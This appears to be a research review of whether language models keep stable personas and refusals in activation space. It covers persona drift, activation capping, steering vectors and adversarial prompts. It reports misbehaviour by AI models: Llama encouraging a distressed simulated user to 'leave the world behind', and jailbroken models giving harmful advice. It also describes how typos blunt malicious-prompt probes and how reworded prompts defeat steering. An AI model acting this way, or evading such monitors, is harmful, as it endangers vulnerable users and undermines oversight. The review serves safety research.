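It points in a similar direction to the one along which the role vectors vary most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles in that direction, the default Assistant is 0.03 from one end, near roles such as evaluator and consultant. Bards and ghosts are towards the other end.

So the Assistant sits at the edge of the range of characters. Averages of this kind can't show whether a boundary separates it from its neighbours, and other evidence suggests that the characters overlap. *Many Are My Names* (2026) identifies sparse autoencoder features that make a model behave like the Assistant. On average, features for the Assistant's typical traits were active in 82 per cent of samples when the model was the Assistant and in 57 per cent when it played another role. In every role, at least one of these features was active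 almost all the time.

The Assistant's position also varies with language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports an average projection of 47 for languages with plenty of training data and 20 for those with little. If the Assistant persona has a basin, models may start much closer to its edge in some languages than in others.

Steering a model along the axis makes it act more or less like the Assistant. When Qwen was told to act as an economist, it still said without steering that Alibaba had developed it. When it was steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose under stronger steering. To test steering towards the Assistant, Lu and colleagues used 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful character. These succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time without steering.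 Steering made harmful answers much rarer, mostly because the models gave harmless advice instead, and refusals rose only slightly.

As with refusal steering, a threshold on the axis could produce these effects as easily as a basin could. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), the same steering vector affected different characters differently. When the model played an evil persona, steering raised its rated evilness from 3.14 to 4.9. When it played the Assistant, the rating stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength. Yet at a strength where the evil persona complied with 95 per cent of harmful requests, the Assistant complied with 45 per cent. Steering can apparently weaken the Assistant's refusals without making the rest of its character evil, which is hard to explain if one basin keeps the whole character stable.

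### Which conversations produce drift

Models also leave the default character without any steering, which researchers call persona drift. Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, a simulated user in distress said they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama encouraged them.

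Drift from the Assistant matters for safety, but distance isn't the only factor. The team had models play a role in one turn, then asked a harmful question in the next. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the demon role led to more harmful answers than the angel role, even though the two are about equally far from the Assistant.

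To find out what causes drift, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages into vectors representing their meaning and used these to predict the model's next position on the axis. The messages explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in the change since the previous turn. The team concludes that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and less on its previous position.

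If the model is in a basin, its earlier position should affect its next one, because a state deep inside a basin is harder to dislodge. The two percentages look like evidence against this, and a process with no memory would produce similar ones. In such a process, if the latest message explains 60 per cent of the variation in position and the positions predicted from consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.5, the message explains about 11 per cent of the variation in the change in position. However, users respond to what the model has just said, so their messages also carry information about its earlier position. Predicting position from both the message and the previous position would show how much memory there is.

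*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes another explanation, attention decay, in which a growing conversation gradually outweighs the system prompt. This could explain how models lose characters assigned by a system prompt, but it doesn't apply to the drift experiments, because the models in them had no system prompt.

Coding doesn't always keep a model in its default character. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) paused a real coding session of 1,242 user turns at several points and asked 23 models unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. A control used meaningless filler of the same length. In 17 of the models, the real session lowered a four-level score for assistant-like tone by at least 0.3 points. Often the drop was present at the first measurement and didn't grow steadily. This differs from what Lu and colleagues found for coding,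 but their conversations were far shorter, and they measured activations instead of tone.

### Holding the persona in place from outside

Lu and colleagues prevent drift with activation capping, which changes an activation only if it falls too low on the Assistant Axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. With τ = 20, an activation at 14 moves up to 20 and one at 25 stays where it is, whereas ordinary steering would shift both.

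The team chose τ from the positions of 912,000 answers that the models gave as themselves or in other roles. Setting it at the 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. That percentile is close to the default Assistant's average position, so the cap must also shift many ordinary activations. The team applied the cap at every token, in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

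With these settings, harmful answers to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 per cent, while scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. The team selected the settings using these same kinds of test, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. The jailbreaks originally worked 65 to 89 per cent of the time, so roughly a quarter to a third of them still work after the reduction. When the team replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped Llama identified the distress and suggested contact with other people.

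This clamp would be unnecessary if the default character sat in a deep basin. Drift alone doesn't rule out a basin, since a persistent user can push a state out of one. But the simulated users weren't trying to break the model, and some only talked about their feelings, so any basin must be shallow compared with the pressure of an ordinary emotional conversation. Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

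Capping was also useful only when applied to several layers at once. If later layers drew activations towards the Assistant, moving an activation into the Assistant's range at one layer should have been enough to keep it there. Apparently the later layers move it out again, perhaps because attention keeps bringing in information about the other character from earlier tokens.

### Returning to the default

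In several cases, models did return to their good character, contrary to the prediction. In one conversation that Lu and colleagues studied, a jailbreak turned Qwen into a broker of insider information who readily gave unethical advice. The user then asked ordinary how-to questions, and Qwen's activations gradually moved back into the Assistant's range. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor". But their own analysis found that how-to questions push a model towards the Assistant, so Qwen returned while being pushed back, which is different from returning because the jailbreak's push had stopped.

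Ding and colleagues restored the usual tone in nearly all the models they tested by inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed the expected kind of answer. Control insertions suggest that the tone reset because of the interruption itself, and that the reminder's content mattered little. This result is closer to a return to a basin after the pressure stops, although the interruption also adds new text.

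Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied what happens when a model loses an assigned character. A personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as someone else because a software fault sent the persona's instructions only on the first turn of a session. In reconstructions with this fault, the same failure occurred in 37 of 40 sessions, after 1 to 15 automated status checks. It occurred in none of the 20 sessions that had the instructions on every turn. Restoring the instructions partway through a conversation brought the persona back in all five sessions tested.

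These agents ended up with the default identity. Even among those that seemed to be behaving normally again, only 1 of 18 identified as Paul when asked who was speaking, compared with all 17 that had the instructions throughout. It looks as if they fell into a default basin, but they still had a long system prompt from Claude Code, the coding tool they ran on, which may have favoured the Claude identity.

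The identity the model took on after the instructions disappeared also depended on the earlier conversation. When that conversation was full of references to Paul, none of 20 sessions lost the persona. A system with two basins would depend on its history in the same way. However, the earlier conversation was still in the model's context, so self-conditioning explains the difference without any pull in activation space.

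### Traits that resist steering

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to build persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Persona vectors are steering vectors made from answers that do and don't show a trait. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100. The researchers called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points at full steering strength. They called it steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points, and intractable if it started below 70 and barely moved or if they couldn't extract a vector.

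All nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models, as were empathy and trustworthiness. Exaggeration, hallucination and flattery were among the easiest traits to increase. But the natural traits were harder to increase partly because they already scored high, and a trait that scores 95 can rise by only 5. Zeng and colleagues steered only towards traits, so they didn't test whether a natural trait resists removal.

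They also applied two vectors at once for each of the 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. In some pairs both traits remained strong, in others one suppressed the other, and in the rest both weakened by more than 20 points compared with steering each alone.

| Type of pair | Both remained | One suppressed | Both weakened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
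| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 | 48 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 | 120 |

In all 40 pairs where both traits weakened, both were steerable. When a natural trait was paired with a steerable one, at worst the natural trait suppressed the steerable one. Zeng and colleagues describe the natural traits as anchors, which would fit a basin around the default character. But this evidence comes from only three natural traits out of 19. The experimenters also added each natural trait's own vector at full strength, which may have kept it in place. A fairer test would steer only the other trait and measure whether the natural one persists.

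A trait may seem resistant to steering only because its vector was badly extracted. Gpt-oss-20b refused to write examples of evil answers, so the standard method produced no vector for evil. The team instead extracted one from a version of the model fine-tuned to be amoral. When they added this vector to the original model, the evil score reached about 62 out of 100, showing that the original could be steered towards evil.

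*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that steering against a flattery vector raised how often a model challenged users who needed it only from 16 to 20 per cent. A vector built from examples of constructive challenge raised it to 39 per cent. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering towards identities such as Marie Curie or a doctor scored 40 to 60 points worse than asking for them in the prompt. The model could play those roles, so the poor scores were due to the vectors.

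If a basin keeps the behaviour stable, small steering vectors in any direction should fail to change it, including directions in which a well-chosen prompt would move the activations. If the steering vector was poorly chosen, a different one of the same length should work. Zeng and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random ones of equal length, and they acknowledge that their claims are about behaviour, not its mechanism.

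The experiment that steered gpt-oss towards evil did produce one sign of a return to its usual behaviour. When the steered model still refused, it often started reasoning towards a harmful answer, wrote that it was doing so, and went back to its safety policy. Steering was still applied at every token, so this recovery was stronger than one that happens after steering stops. But the model recovered through text it had written, and gpt-oss is trained to consult safety policies as it reasons. This learned self-correction doesn't require activations to return by themselves.

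### Paraphrases of an identity document

Clustering studies test whether different descriptions of one character produce similar activations. In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) took a 609-word document that defines an agent called YAR, wrote seven paraphrases of it, and compared them with documents for seven other agents, including a financial analyst and a fitness coach. For each document, he averaged the activations of all its tokens at three layers. The table shows the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity).

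| Model | Layer | Among YAR documents | From YAR to other agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 0.41 |
| | 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0329 | 0.37 |
| | 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0221 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 0.0035 | 0.0107 | 0.33 |
| | 16 | 0.0032 | 0.0082 | 0.39 |
| | 24 | 0.0027 | 0.0075 | 0.36 |

The YAR documents clearly cluster. In Llama, Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in units of the data's spread, was above 1.88 at every layer, and values over 0.8 conventionally count as large. The distances among the YAR documents shrink between the first and last layers measured, but so do their distances to other agents. Vasilenko takes the first change as a sign of progressive convergence. In Gemma, however, the ratio of the distances among YAR documents to their distances to other agents is slightly higher at layer 24 than at layer 8, so the paraphrases don't converge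 relative to the other agents.

The clustering isn't specific to YAR either. Vasilenko wrote seven paraphrases for one of the other agents, and these also clustered. At layer 24 in Llama, their average distance from each other was 0.0084, compared with 0.0285 from YAR's documents. YAR's cluster was somewhat tighter, but its document was about four times as long. Vasilenko acknowledges that paraphrases of any coherent document probably cluster. Studies of reworded prompts show the same effect.

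Averaging over all the tokens makes the result hard to connect to behaviour. The model predicts its next word from the last token's activation, and when Vasilenko used only that activation, the clustering disappeared. At layer 8 in Llama, the average distance was 0.234 within the YAR group and 0.238 between groups. He suggests that the last token mainly represents what comes next in the text. A basin would have to act on the last token's activation to control the answer directly, although attention can still carry information about the character from earlier tokens to later ones.

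The average also responds strongly to the type of text. At layer 24 in Llama, a scientific paper about YAR moved it 65 per cent of the way from a neutral prompt to the YAR cluster, and an unrelated paper on protein folding moved it about 55 per cent. Vasilenko shows that similar documents have similar averages, which he calls "a geometric claim". He does not make the dynamical claim that the network pulls a displaced activation back.

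### What an iterated function system requires

Vasilenko borrows his idea of attractors from Chytas and Singh, who describe language models as iterated function systems. Such a system is a finite set of maps f₁, …, f_N, all of them contractions. A map f is a contraction if there is a constant c below 1 such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c · |x − y|

for every pair of points x and y. Starting from a set of points S, we apply all the maps and combine the results:

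F(S) = f₁(S) ∪ … ∪ f_N(S)

Repeating this step brings any non-empty, closed and bounded starting set ever closer to the same set, the attractor, which F leaves unchanged. Chytas and Singh mostly use one map per concept, φ(V) = MV + t, where M is a matrix and t a vector. The map is a contraction if M reduces every vector to at most a fixed fraction c of its length, with c less than 1. With c = 0.8, ten repetitions reduce any distance to at most 11 per cent of its original size.

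A contraction has only one basin, so the map for Narnia would draw in a question about Star Wars as surely as one about Narnia. To keep the topics apart, the network has to apply different maps to different prompts. The theory doesn't explain how the map is selected, but this determines where one basin ends and the next begins, and therefore when a small edit to a prompt would change the behaviour.

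Neither study measured contraction, and Chytas and Singh built it into their fit. They estimated each attractor by averaging the activations of prompts about a concept, but any group of prompts has an average, whether or not activations are drawn to it. They also chose the layer where the concepts were most clearly separated, which favours finding clusters. The averages are useful for steering. Subtracting the average for toxic text lowered a toxicity score for Llama 2 7B's output from 71.6 to 37.7. However, subtracting a vector can change behaviour without any contraction.

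A contraction must shrink differences in every direction. Individual layers don't seem to do this, since the eigenvalues Patrawala and colleagues measured imply that disturbances grow in some directions. Several layers together might still shrink the differences between real prompts, which may lie mostly in the other directions. To find out, an experimenter would have to take pairs of prompts about the same character and compare the distance between their activations at each layer with the distance at the layer before.

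## Studies that change the prompt, from typos to adversarial wording

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that changed activations directly, but a user can only change the text. If basins explain why behaviour survives rewording, edits that preserve the behaviour should keep the activations inside a region, and edits that flip it should move them across the region's boundary. Testing this requires recording activations and behaviour for the same prompts, with edits of both kinds, and few studies do so. Zhou and colleagues recorded which rewordings turned a refusal into an unsafe answer, but not what happened inside the models. Most of the clustering studies recorded activations but not whether the behaviour changed.

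### Rewrites that turn a right answer into a wrong one

The study that comes closest to supplying the missing link uses exam questions rather than refusals. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and on six rewrites of each question, which, for example, added a red herring or rearranged a sentence. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly but got 193 of their 2,394 rewrites wrong, or 8 per cent. The equivalent figure for Gemma 4 31B was 7 per cent.

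The team used three numbers to predict which rewrites would fail:

- The margin is the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the best wrong one, on the original question.
- The displacement is the distance between the last token's activations for the original and the rewrite, at one layer.
- The gain is that distance a few layers later, divided by the displacement. A gain below 1 means contraction.

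In Qwen, the margin alone predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.869, and all three measures together reached 0.953. In Gemma, the AUROCs were 0.787 and 0.910. The team tested each prediction on questions and types of rewrite not used in the fitting. The pattern also appeared among rewrites of the same question, so hard questions don't explain it. For 92 questions, Qwen got some rewrites right and others wrong. When the team paired a failed rewrite with a successful one of the same question, the failed one had the larger displacement in 68 per cent of pairs and the larger gain in 78 per cent.

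Rewrites that flip an answer tend to move the activations further, and the later layers tend to amplify the difference more. The basin account requires roughly this pattern. However, the team chose which layers to measure using the MMLU results, and the prediction is less impressive on new material. On 604 rewrites of questions from ReClor, a test of logical reading, the three numbers reached 0.926 in Qwen, while the margin alone reached 0.956. Only 15 of those rewrites failed, so neither figure is precise.

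A simple test for boundary crossing did not work. Halfway through Qwen's layers, the team measured the slope of the margin with respect to the activation to estimate the distance to the boundary. A rewrite should fail if it moves the activation further than that distance. The test predicted failures with an AUROC of only 0.683, and almost no rewrite crossed the estimated boundary. The estimate assumes a flat boundary and uses the slope at a single point, so the real boundary may have a different shape or become visible only in later layers.

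### Moving the activation back

Hu and colleagues also took 187 failed rewrites and moved the last token's activation at layer 54 of Qwen's 64 partway back to its value for the original question.

| Displacement removed | Average rise in margin | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.11 | 17.6% |
| 50% | 2.27 | 51.3% |
| 75% | 3.48 | 69.0% |
| 100% | 4.79 | 80.7% |

The margin is a difference between two scores, so the middle column is in effect a plot of log-odds, which is the check that distinguishes a threshold from a plateau. The plot is almost a straight line. If the original activation lay on a plateau, the last quarter of the way back should have added almost nothing to the margin, but it added more than any other quarter. Averaging over many rewrites can't explain this, because if each curve were flat near the original activation, the average would be flat there too. The main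 limitation is that plateaus build up over many layers and only ten remain after layer 54, so the same experiment at an early layer would be a better test.

Direction matters far more than distance. For 72 failed rewrites, moving the activation halfway back corrected 51.4 per cent of the answers, while a random push of the same length corrected 2.8 per cent. The team also split the later difference into a part along the earlier difference and a part at right angles to it:

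δ_later = (1 + q) · δ_earlier + r

Here q measures how much the layers stretched or shrank the original difference, and r is what they added in new directions. Most of the extra gain in failed rewrites came from r. *Detecting the Disturbance* did not determine whether a disturbance that fades along its own direction has vanished or turned into other directions. In these failures, much of the difference between the two runs lay in new directions.

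The team replaced the direction of r in each failed rewrite with the direction from a successful rewrite of the same question, keeping every length the same. This corrected 33 of 44 answers (75 per cent), compared with about 39 per cent for random directions. Doing the reverse made 34 per cent of correct answers wrong, compared with about 1 per cent for random directions. Two rewrites can therefore be equally far from the original question, with equal gain, and still lead to different answers.

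Moving closer to the original run doesn't guarantee the original answer either. In Gemma, the team pushed activations at layer 38 in directions taken from other questions and in mirror images of those directions, with both kinds of push ending equally close to the original activation. By layer 45, the mirrored pushes had brought the run closer to the original than the other pushes had, but they corrected no more answers.

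In another experiment, the team put the answer options in four different orders, using only questions that Qwen answered correctly in all four. Of the 32 rewrites that failed in at least one order, 28 failed in only one, and none failed in all four. If every phrasing of a question fell into a basin for its correct answer, the order of the options shouldn't matter much. The boundary seems to depend on the whole prompt, including its layout, so a rewrite that works in one prompt may fail in another.

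These findings all concern a single token, the answer letter. Nobody has yet published an equivalent study of refusal that records the activations for matched rewordings that do and don't change whether the model refuses.

### Typos, random words and shuffled text

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested cruder edits that made no attempt to preserve meaning. They damaged 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and gave them to four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. The table shows how much the smallest GPT-2's continuation changed when they damaged 5, 30 or 50 per cent of a passage, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different).

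| Type of damage | 5% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

Typos do so much damage partly because a misspelled word splits into different tokens, so an edit that a reader barely notices can greatly change the model's input. The percentages also count different units, since changing 5 per cent of the characters affects far more than 5 per cent of the words.

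These figures don't look like a plateau, but the measure is strict, because one different word early in a continuation can change everything after it, even if the new text is just as sensible. The models also had no task, so there was no behaviour to preserve.

An earlier study, *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently* (emilyzfliu, 2026), compared the smallest GPT-2's activations for clean and damaged text layer by layer. With random tokens or shuffling, the activations stayed similar in the early layers and diverged most in the middle and late ones. With half the tokens replaced, the cosine similarity fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. The output got worse smoothly as the number of random tokens rose, with no threshold, and emilyzfliu concludes that the model does not correct for them.

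This conflicts with the idea that layers absorb any disturbance, but less directly than it seems. A random token changes the text's meaning, and a network that removes only meaningless differences should preserve that change. Attention also brings in information from altered tokens at every layer, whereas an injected vector enters the network only once. As with the refusal curves, an average over many passages can be smooth even if each passage has a sharp threshold.

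Chan and colleagues used activation patching to find which parts of GPT-2 account for its worse predictions on corrupted text. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on the clean text. This requires the tokens of both texts to line up, so they tested only random tokens and shuffling. They used only the smallest GPT-2, which has 144 heads. Replacing a head's output tended to help most when the head was one that copies, meaning that it raises the probability of whatever token it attends to. The correlation between a head's copying score and the recovery in prediction was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling. It stayed positive when they accounted for each head's layer and the size of its weights.

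A wrong token plausibly does harm because these heads pass it on, an explanation that doesn't require regions in activation space. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, because the correlation doesn't show that copying itself is responsible. Heads with a strong influence on the output may score high on both measures.

Typos that leave the answer unchanged can move activations a long way. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi studied probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, used here to detect malicious prompts. An ordinary typo rotated the vector that the probe reads by 43 to 56 degrees at the altered token, but the model's response stayed substantially the same. The effect dropped below 15 per cent within about ten tokens.

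The drop occurs from token to token rather than from layer to layer, so it only resembles contraction. Each later token has its own activation, to which the misspelled word contributes little. The response may have stayed the same because it hardly depended on the altered token's activation, not because that activation stayed in a region. Typos affected the probe more than the model. With about three typos per message, the probe detected 12 percentage points fewer malicious prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

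### What paraphrases have in common

Paraphrases are a fairer test because they keep the meaning the same, though models sometimes still change their answers. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) changed only the names or the number formats in 677 maths problems and found that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were surprisingly fragile.

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, looked for the part of an activation that paraphrasing leaves alone. They built 1,400 groups of sentences, each with an original, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. For each group they searched for directions v with a high ratio

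λ(v) = (variation along v when the meaning changes) / (variation along v between paraphrases)

On this approach, the directions with the highest ratios carry the meaning, and the rest of the space carries mostly wording. The team then replaced only the meaning component of one sentence's activation with that of another and measured the KL divergence between the old and new next-token predictions. Across nine models of 4 to 16 billion parameters, the divergence was 0.03 to 0.05 when the replacement came from a paraphrase, 0.34 to 0.43 when it came from a sentence in the same group with a different meaning, and close to 1 when it came from another group.

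The figure for paraphrases is low partly because the method picks directions along which paraphrases barely differ, so swapping that component barely moves the activation. The team tested the directions on different sentences from those used to find them, which shows that the directions generalise within a group. But it did not compare activation changes of equal size, so we can't tell whether the network is robust to the difference between paraphrases or the difference was just very small.

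The opposite swap is more informative about the basin account. When the team replaced the rest of the activation, where paraphrases do differ, the predictions changed noticeably even if the replacement came from a paraphrase, and the change grew with depth. If the network absorbed differences in wording, this swap should have had little effect. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that the wording component still contains some meaning, which is possible, but then meaning and wording don't separate cleanly.

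In the experiment, the highest ratios generally rose with depth, and the separation was clearest in the middle and late layers. If the first few layers alone discarded the wording, the separation should have levelled off after them. As with the relative curves from patching, though, a rising ratio doesn't show contraction.

### Why tolerance of random noise says little about attacks

Many of the experiments in earlier sections pushed activations in random directions. If a flat boundary lies at distance r from an activation, an attacker who knows where it is can cross it with a push of length r, while a random push in a high-dimensional space moves the activation mostly parallel to the boundary.

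Let n be the direction straight towards the boundary and u a random direction, both of length 1. After a push of length t, the activation has moved t(u·n) towards the boundary, so it arrives when

t = r / (u·n)

The squares of u's d components add up to 1. No component is special, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical size of u·n is 1/√d. Substituting this gives

t ≈ r√d

For d = 4,096, the square root is 64, so a random push typically has to be 64 times as long as a direct one. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and never reach it. In high dimensions u·n closely follows a bell curve, which gives the share of random pushes that cross:

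| Length of push | Random pushes that cross the boundary |
|---|---|
| 16r | 0.003% |
| 32r | 2.3% |
| 64r | 16% |
| 128r | 31% |

A thousand random pushes of length 16r would probably leave the output unchanged, and an experimenter might report a wide plateau, even though a push of length r in the right direction would change the output. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2's output barely changed until a random rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the activation sideways by 64 per cent of its length. The smallest GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. If the boundary is flat, dividing 64 per cent by √768 puts it just over 2 per cent of the activation's length away. The real boundary may be further away, but the random rotations can't rule out one this close.

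The same calculation shows why random pushes are a weak control. Almost any direction that bears on the answer will beat them. Hu and colleagues used a tougher comparison in a later experiment, where they corrected the output of one attention layer in Qwen. Corrections computed from the original wording of the same question fixed 16 of 37 failures. Corrections borrowed from other questions with the same correct letter fixed 10 in 148 attempts, and random ones fixed none in 148. So the useful direction is largely specific to the question, not just a push towards a particular letter.

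The factor of 64 assumes one flat boundary. If many boundaries surround the activation, a random push will hit one of them sooner. The factor also assumes that the attacker can move the activation in any direction, but someone typing a prompt can reach only activations that some text produces.

Chan and colleagues compared an attack that replaced tokens with chosen ones against a control that put random tokens in the same places. With up to 5 per cent of the tokens replaced, GPT-2's average negative log-likelihood per token, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well, rose from 3.92 to 4.81 with random tokens and to 5.38 with chosen ones. The attack had a larger effect than the control in all six models, but in this case the increase was only 1.6 times as large. Part of both increases comes from the inserted tokens themselves, which are hard to predict. Both kinds of edit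 also replace whole tokens, so even the random ones are very different from small random nudges. The advantage of 64 to 1 applies to tiny pushes inside the network, and there is no fixed way to convert it into an advantage in wording.

### Steering vectors on reworded prompts

Developers could use steering to keep a behaviour stable, but only if the steering still worked when prompts were reworded. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) tested this with four ways of building steering vectors, five models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, and yes-or-no questions about traits such as conscientiousness. They used three automatic methods to search for small changes in wording or spelling that kept the meaning similar but made the steered model less likely to give the answer that fits the trait.

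The main measure is the share of questions on which steering still pushes the model towards that answer. In the worst case, with Qwen3-14B and a trait called self-improvement, it fell from 74 to 10 per cent. The paper's summary reports this as a drop of "up to 64%", meaning 64 percentage points. In several other cases the share didn't fall, but only because it started at about half, which is no better than chance.

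After the attack, the probability of the trait's answer was close to 0.25 or lower in nearly every setting. This consistency is less informative than it looks. The search stopped as soon as the probability dropped below 0.3, so successful attacks were bound to end at similar values.

When Le and Le rebuilt their vectors from reworded questions, an automatic method for picking the best layer to steer chose a different layer. The shift was up to 17 layers according to the summary, though the detailed results include average shifts of 20 layers for the largest model. In most cases the new choice was further from the layer where steering worked best. Even so, the rebuilt vectors recovered some of the lost effect in the larger models.

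Rewording the prompt often reversed the steering vector's effect. If the rewording had left the activation in the same stable region, the effect should have stayed much the same. The simplest threshold account doesn't predict a reversal either, because adding a vector v to an activation x always changes the score w·x by the same amount, w·v. A reversal means that the vector's effect depends on where the activation starts. This is evidence against both simple accounts, but only for wordings that a search had selected because steering failed on them. Le and Le also did not measure how far the rewording moved the activations, so we don't know whether any crossed a boundary.

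### What adversarial prompts look like inside a model

In *Probing Latent Subspaces in LLM for AI Security*, Chia and Pan (2025) applied the idea of attractors to jailbreaks, proposing that safe and jailbroken answers correspond to two semi-stable states in Llama 3.1 8B. They collected successful and failed jailbreak attempts and trained a probe to distinguish them using the activation just before the model's first word. The probe was right 69.4 per cent of the time at its best layer. A classifier given only a numerical summary of the prompt's text, and nothing from inside Llama, was right 56.4 per cent of the time.

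The activations therefore contain some information about whether an attack will work, and the basin account needs this kind of link between activations and behaviour. But if the activation had already settled into one of two distinct basins before the answer began, a probe should score much higher than 69 per cent, unless the outcome depends heavily on chance as the model writes.

Chia and Pan then added the average difference between the two groups to the activations of prompts that had produced safe answers. They picked 99 prompts on which this had led to a jailbroken answer in both of two trial runs, and tested them again. The effect was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level on nine of them, but up to about five could pass by chance. Random vectors had no significant effect on those nine prompts, as we should expect in 4,096 dimensions. The shift remained visible in later layers,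 which Chia and Pan took as a sign of a stable altered state. However, additions to the residual stream persist by default, so this doesn't indicate an attractor.

Fay, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holes in Latent Space*, compared the overall shape of the activations using persistent homology. This method draws a ball around every point in a cloud and lets the balls grow. As they touch, points join into clusters and rings of points form loops, which later fill in. The method records the ball size at which each loop appears and disappears. The team applied it to six models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The models received a user's request together with a retrieved document, into which an attacker had sometimes inserted instructions.

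Activations for the documents with inserted instructions were more spread out and formed fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. A simple classifier using such features separated the two kinds of input perfectly, but each item it classified summarised 4,096 activations, so this doesn't show that it could recognise a single malicious prompt. Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) also report in *The Shape of Vulnerability* that adversarial inputs change the shape of activation space in recognisable ways.

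These results are hard to connect to basins. Fay and colleagues sorted the inputs by whether the document contained an attack, not by whether the model obeyed it, so the difference may reflect the text alone. The inserted instructions ranged from coding tasks to jailbreaks, and varied text should produce scattered activations. If attacks worked by drawing activations towards one harmful state, we would expect those activations to cluster rather than scatter. Like the clustering studies, this work doesn't test whether activations return after being perturbed.

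### Manifold of Failure: basins of prompts

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "basin" in another sense. It maps the prompts that lead to harmful answers on a grid of 25 by 25 cells. One axis is how indirect a request is, from a plain question to a metaphor or hypothetical, and the other is how much authority the prompt claims. A search algorithm repeatedly altered prompts, sent them to the model being tested, and placed each one in a cell. Two other models scored the answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and each cell kept the prompt with the most harmful answer so far. The paper calls connected areas with scores above 0.5 "behavioral attraction basins".

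| Model | Cells filled, of 625 | Filled cells above 0.5 | Highest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 (93.9%) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 (64.3%) | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 (0%) | 0.50 | 0.47 |

These basins are regions of prompts with bad outputs. Munshi and colleagues measured no activations, and only the search, which they designed to look for harmful answers, moves towards an attractor in the experiment. The 93.9 per cent figure means that in nearly every cell the search filled, it found at least one prompt that Llama answered harmfully. It isn't the share of all such prompts that Llama answers harmfully, because each cell keeps only its worst prompt.

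The result for GPT-5-Mini depends on the threshold. Its highest score was exactly 0.50, just too low to count, and its average was 0.47, so at least 70 per cent of its filled cells must have scored above 0.4. The model seems much safer than the other two, since the search found no clearly harmful answer in 15,000 attempts, but the contrast between 0 and 64.3 per cent exaggerates the difference.

Munshi and colleagues also argue that no defence that rewrites prompts smoothly can remove these basins without affecting safe prompts. They tested three defences on Llama. With the strongest, 91.5 per cent of filled cells still scored above 0.5, but the search could fill only 18.7 per cent of the grid, down from 63 per cent. Just 27.3 per cent of the original basin cells survived. Their mathematical guarantee is also very weak here. It says that a prompt's score after the defence is at least

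0.5 − L · K · (distance to the nearest safe prompt)

where L and K limit how fast the score and the defence can change from one prompt to the next. With their estimates for this defence, L · K is about 89, so the guaranteed minimum drops below zero at a distance of 0.006. Scores can't be negative, so beyond that distance no result could have contradicted the guarantee.

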